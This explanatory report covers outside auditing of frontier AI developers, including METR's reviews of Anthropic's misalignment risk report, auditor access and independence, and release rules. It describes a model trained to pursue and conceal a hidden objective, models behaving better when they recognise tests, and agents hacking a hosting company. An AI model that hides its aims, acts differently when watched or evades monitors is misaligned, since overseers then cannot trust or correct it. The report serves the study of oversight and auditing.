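The last two obstacles reinforce each other in a competitive market. A company that checks its agents thoroughly pays for the staff, computing and delays, while many of the benefits go to people outside it, such as the detectives who don't receive a false tip. A competitor that checks less can release sooner and charge less. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some releases or paused some training, but that neither is stopping. By publishing its October report, Anthropic showed that a company can act against the short-term incentive, at least when public attention to AI risk is high.

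Rao and colleagues also list questions that practitioners have not settled, including how often to monitor, how to avoid placing the burden on users, and how to divide the work between automated and human checks. Evidence such as the error rates for Claude Code's classifier could help answer the last question, but few companies publish any. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods, from field studies to incident monitoring.

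The study collects expert opinion and doesn't measure how common the problems are. People who attend a workshop on monitoring probably care about it more than most, and a paper found through another paper's citations may repeat the same concerns. A problem could therefore come up often because it is widespread or because this group is especially interested in it. To find out how often deployed agents take unintended actions, many companies would have to search their logs in a comparable way and report what they find. Participants complained that companies share too little about incidents, and the Philadelphia police learned of their incident only because Anthropic told them.

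## METR's review of Anthropic: what outside auditors can see

METR, the nonprofit that tested chain-of-thought monitoring with mathematics clues, has reviewed unpublished material from Anthropic several times since 2025. On 20 October 2026 it released Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review examines Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but they thought Anthropic's evidence was too weak for them to be sure.

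### Anthropic's argument

The claim comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document from August that also covers automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change in Anthropic's rating from "very low" to "low" and the lapse in the title, which Anthropic disclosed in the *Risk Report*.

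Anthropic makes eight claims in its case on misalignment. Among other things, it argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about does little expected harm, and that severe misalignment it has overlooked is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour everywhere. It also argues that safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxes would probably limit the damage from most of the misalignment it considers. The document includes Claude's review of the assessment, which can't count for much if Claude's trustworthiness is in question.

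A simplified version of such an argument multiplies three probabilities:

$$R = p_{\text{misaligned}} \times p_{\text{capable}} \times p_{\text{unstopped}}$$

An auditor can estimate the risk by multiplying the chance that the model has dangerous aims, the chance that such a model could carry them out, and the chance that the safeguards would then fail. Suppose the auditor can't put the chance of dangerous aims below 20% or the chance of the safeguards failing below 50%, but is confident that the chance of the model being capable enough is only 1 in 1,000. The risk is then 1 in 10,000. If the next model is more capable and that last chance rises to 1 in 10, the risk becomes 1 in 100, even though the model's alignment and the safeguards are as good as before.

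METR agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. Its conclusion therefore doesn't carry over to a more capable model.

### Why METR found the evidence inadequate

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic's verdict on this model offers little reassurance if it would have been the same for a dangerous one.

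METR worked from the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in monitoring, one of the main safeguards.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after receiving the company's comments and kept all its conclusions. METR and Anthropic also agree on some of the weaknesses. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes.

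In the spring, METR had similarly accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions while criticizing the evidence for it. In a February report, Anthropic had argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low, citing a survey of its staff's use of the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

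### What an auditor can establish at each level of access

The October review was, by its own description, "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's document. The reviewers could check whether the argument was coherent and whether the omissions mattered, but not whether Anthropic had chosen typical examples. Other reviews drew on more evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered written questions and made staff available for interviews.

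| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public report and the released model | Whether the published argument makes sense, and how the model responds to chosen prompts | Whether the company left out contrary evidence |
| The unredacted report | Whether the omissions change the conclusion | Whether the examples are typical |
| Internal documents and interviews | Whether staff can support particular claims | Problems that nobody thought to mention |
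| Weights and training data | Where a suspicious behaviour may have come from | Whether a search that finds nothing missed something |
| Access like an employee's | How safeguards work from day to day, including during training | Whether outsiders would judge the same evidence differently |

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for the last row. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for months, and tests of the model alone can't show whether monitors cover every place where it runs. Apollo gives the example of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest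 in this argument because it is seeking this kind of work, but the example supports the argument.

Anthropic found the fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering transcripts for METR, which shows that an auditor's request can bring a problem to light before the auditor has read anything.

### An audit with a known answer

Auditors of real models rarely find out what they missed. The blind test that Amodei described avoided this problem because the researchers had planted the flaw themselves. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes how Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a hidden objective into a model and asked four teams to find it.

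The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training by predicting what people will prefer. The researchers invented 52 flaws in these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and wrote documents that described them as real. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws. The model also exploited the other five, although nobody had trained it to. This suggests that it had learned a general aim, to do whatever reward models score highly, and not just 47 separate habits. Finally, the researchers trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

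The teams had three days and didn't know what the objective was. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, conversations designed to make the model reveal it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team had only black-box access and no training data, and did not find the objective.

The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, and may also have been unlucky, so its failure can't show which kind of access mattered most. The training data were also unusually helpful because they included documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. If a model developed a bad aim by accident, its training data would probably contain no such description. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that black-box access can be too little than that full access is enough.

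Auditors can also benefit from access that falls between ordinary chat and the model's weights. In a follow-up, the researchers had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and it revealed information that it concealed when writing as the assistant. An ordinary chat service doesn't let a tester do this, but a developer could allow it without handing over the weights.

### Models that recognise a test

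An audit can also go wrong because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations that it takes for real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $r$ of the tests, the auditor will measure a rate of

$$(1-r) \times 5\%$$

At $r = 60\%$ this gives 2%, and at $r = 95\%$ it gives 0.25%. An auditor who knew $r$ could correct for it, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

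Models have been fairly good at distinguishing tests from real use for some time. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as one or the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Artificial tests often contain clues, such as a confidential email in the first folder an agent opens.

Developers and evaluators have used different methods to measure how often models show signs of recognising tests. The figures for Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Sonnet 4.5, and the figure for Claude Fable 5, discussed earlier, comes from its 2026 card.

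| Model | Who ran the tests | Sign of recognition | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Apollo | The model wrote that it might be in a test | 22% of tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo | The same | 58% of tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | The same | About 13% of automated test conversations |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Activations | About 24% of training episodes in coding environments prone to cheating |

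The two rows for Sonnet 4.5 differ by a factor of four because Apollo and Anthropic used different scenarios. The 24% for Fable 5 therefore doesn't mean that newer models recognise fewer tests.

An audit may reveal little if the model recognizes that it is being tested. When Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model wrote about being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR (2026) raised the same problem in March. Its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from that model was that the model's recognition of tests might have weakened the alignment assessment.

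White-box access can partly correct for a model recognising that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activations in Sonnet 4.5 that they associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This better reflects how the model behaves in real use, provided that the researchers found the right activations and didn't disturb anything else.

### Who decides what the public reads

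On 15 October, five days before METR's review came out, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received equipment and workspace at the company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, though it can require redactions.

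METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on far more material than the October review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent over eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

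METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But it explains that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers would want to form their own view. The same problem affects the companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public has to trust METR as well as Anthropic for much of this.

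Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had warned against this a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can check their judgement and other companies can copy safety methods that work. Publication also makes it easier to spot an evaluator who is too friendly with the company.

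Anthropic says it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a good safety and commercial reason to withhold details of how it trains its models. It is a much weaker reason to withhold examples of failed monitoring, unless they would show an attacker how to get past the monitor. A second auditor with the same access could check METR's reading of the redacted evidence without making it public.

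### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard of independence under which evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the autumn assessment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic has also engaged the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation, and acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent work. Accenture's main business includes helping companies deploy AI, so a finding that delayed a popular model could cost Accenture money in that business.

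METR's ties to AI companies are social as well as financial. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Staff also move between the two organisations. Benton (2026) explains one such move, from Anthropic to METR, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*.

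Few people outside the AI companies know how to do this work, so a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the most competent auditors. METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. But it agreed with the company's overall conclusion in the 2025 pilot and in its reviews of May, October and November 2026. Both an honest auditor of low-risk models and one reluctant to cause trouble would have done the same, so outsiders need the evidence to tell them apart.

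The objection about the evaluators' authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but an AI company can ask its evaluators to leave, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper that urged developers to keep chains of thought readable.

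OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to Korbak, the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

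Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can have a duty to speak to an evaluator and still share something a policy forbids. Outsiders cannot judge without seeing the messages and the policy. Whoever is right, employees at OpenAI now have reason to be careful about what they tell an auditor. Rules written in advance about what they may share would protect both sides.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements fall short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

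### What companies have promised and what the law requires

OpenAI presents these agreements as part of its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

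The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is looser. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

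Binding rules require less. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but not to get an outside auditor's approval before release. In Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, but Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that neither it nor its two main rival bills had become law by 4 December.

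### Should a model need to pass an audit before release?

Without such a law, an audit can only inform people who have the power to act, such as the company's managers, its customers or a regulator. That information can still change what they do. For example, a hospital can raise a sepsis model's alert threshold after reading an independent test of the model. But a developer under competitive pressure can read a critical review and release the model anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the criticism that Anthropic's safety policy no longer commits the company to slowing down or stopping on its own when it can't show that the risks are under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

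If every developer had to pass an audit before releasing a model, a bad result could stop a release. Careful developers also wouldn't lose customers to competitors that skipped the audit. Aircraft makers already can't sell a design until a regulator has certified it.

AI auditors, however, lack the agreed methods that aviation regulators have. METR concluded that the risk was probably low but that the evidence couldn't rule out misalignment. If the law had required a yes-or-no decision, a strict auditor could have blocked the model and a lenient one approved it on the same evidence, so developers would have a reason to look for lenient auditors. Cotra argues that companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify, and that auditors should first produce the evidence from which standards could develop. A rule about release also wouldn't prevent harm that a model does while its developer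 is still training it or using it internally.

Auditors can already check whether monitoring covers every internal use of a model, whether test machines really have no route to the internet, and how many planted examples of misbehaviour the monitors catch. A law could start with these checks. A regulator could require good results on them before a developer uses a new model internally, and again before release, without asking anyone to certify that the model has no hidden aims.
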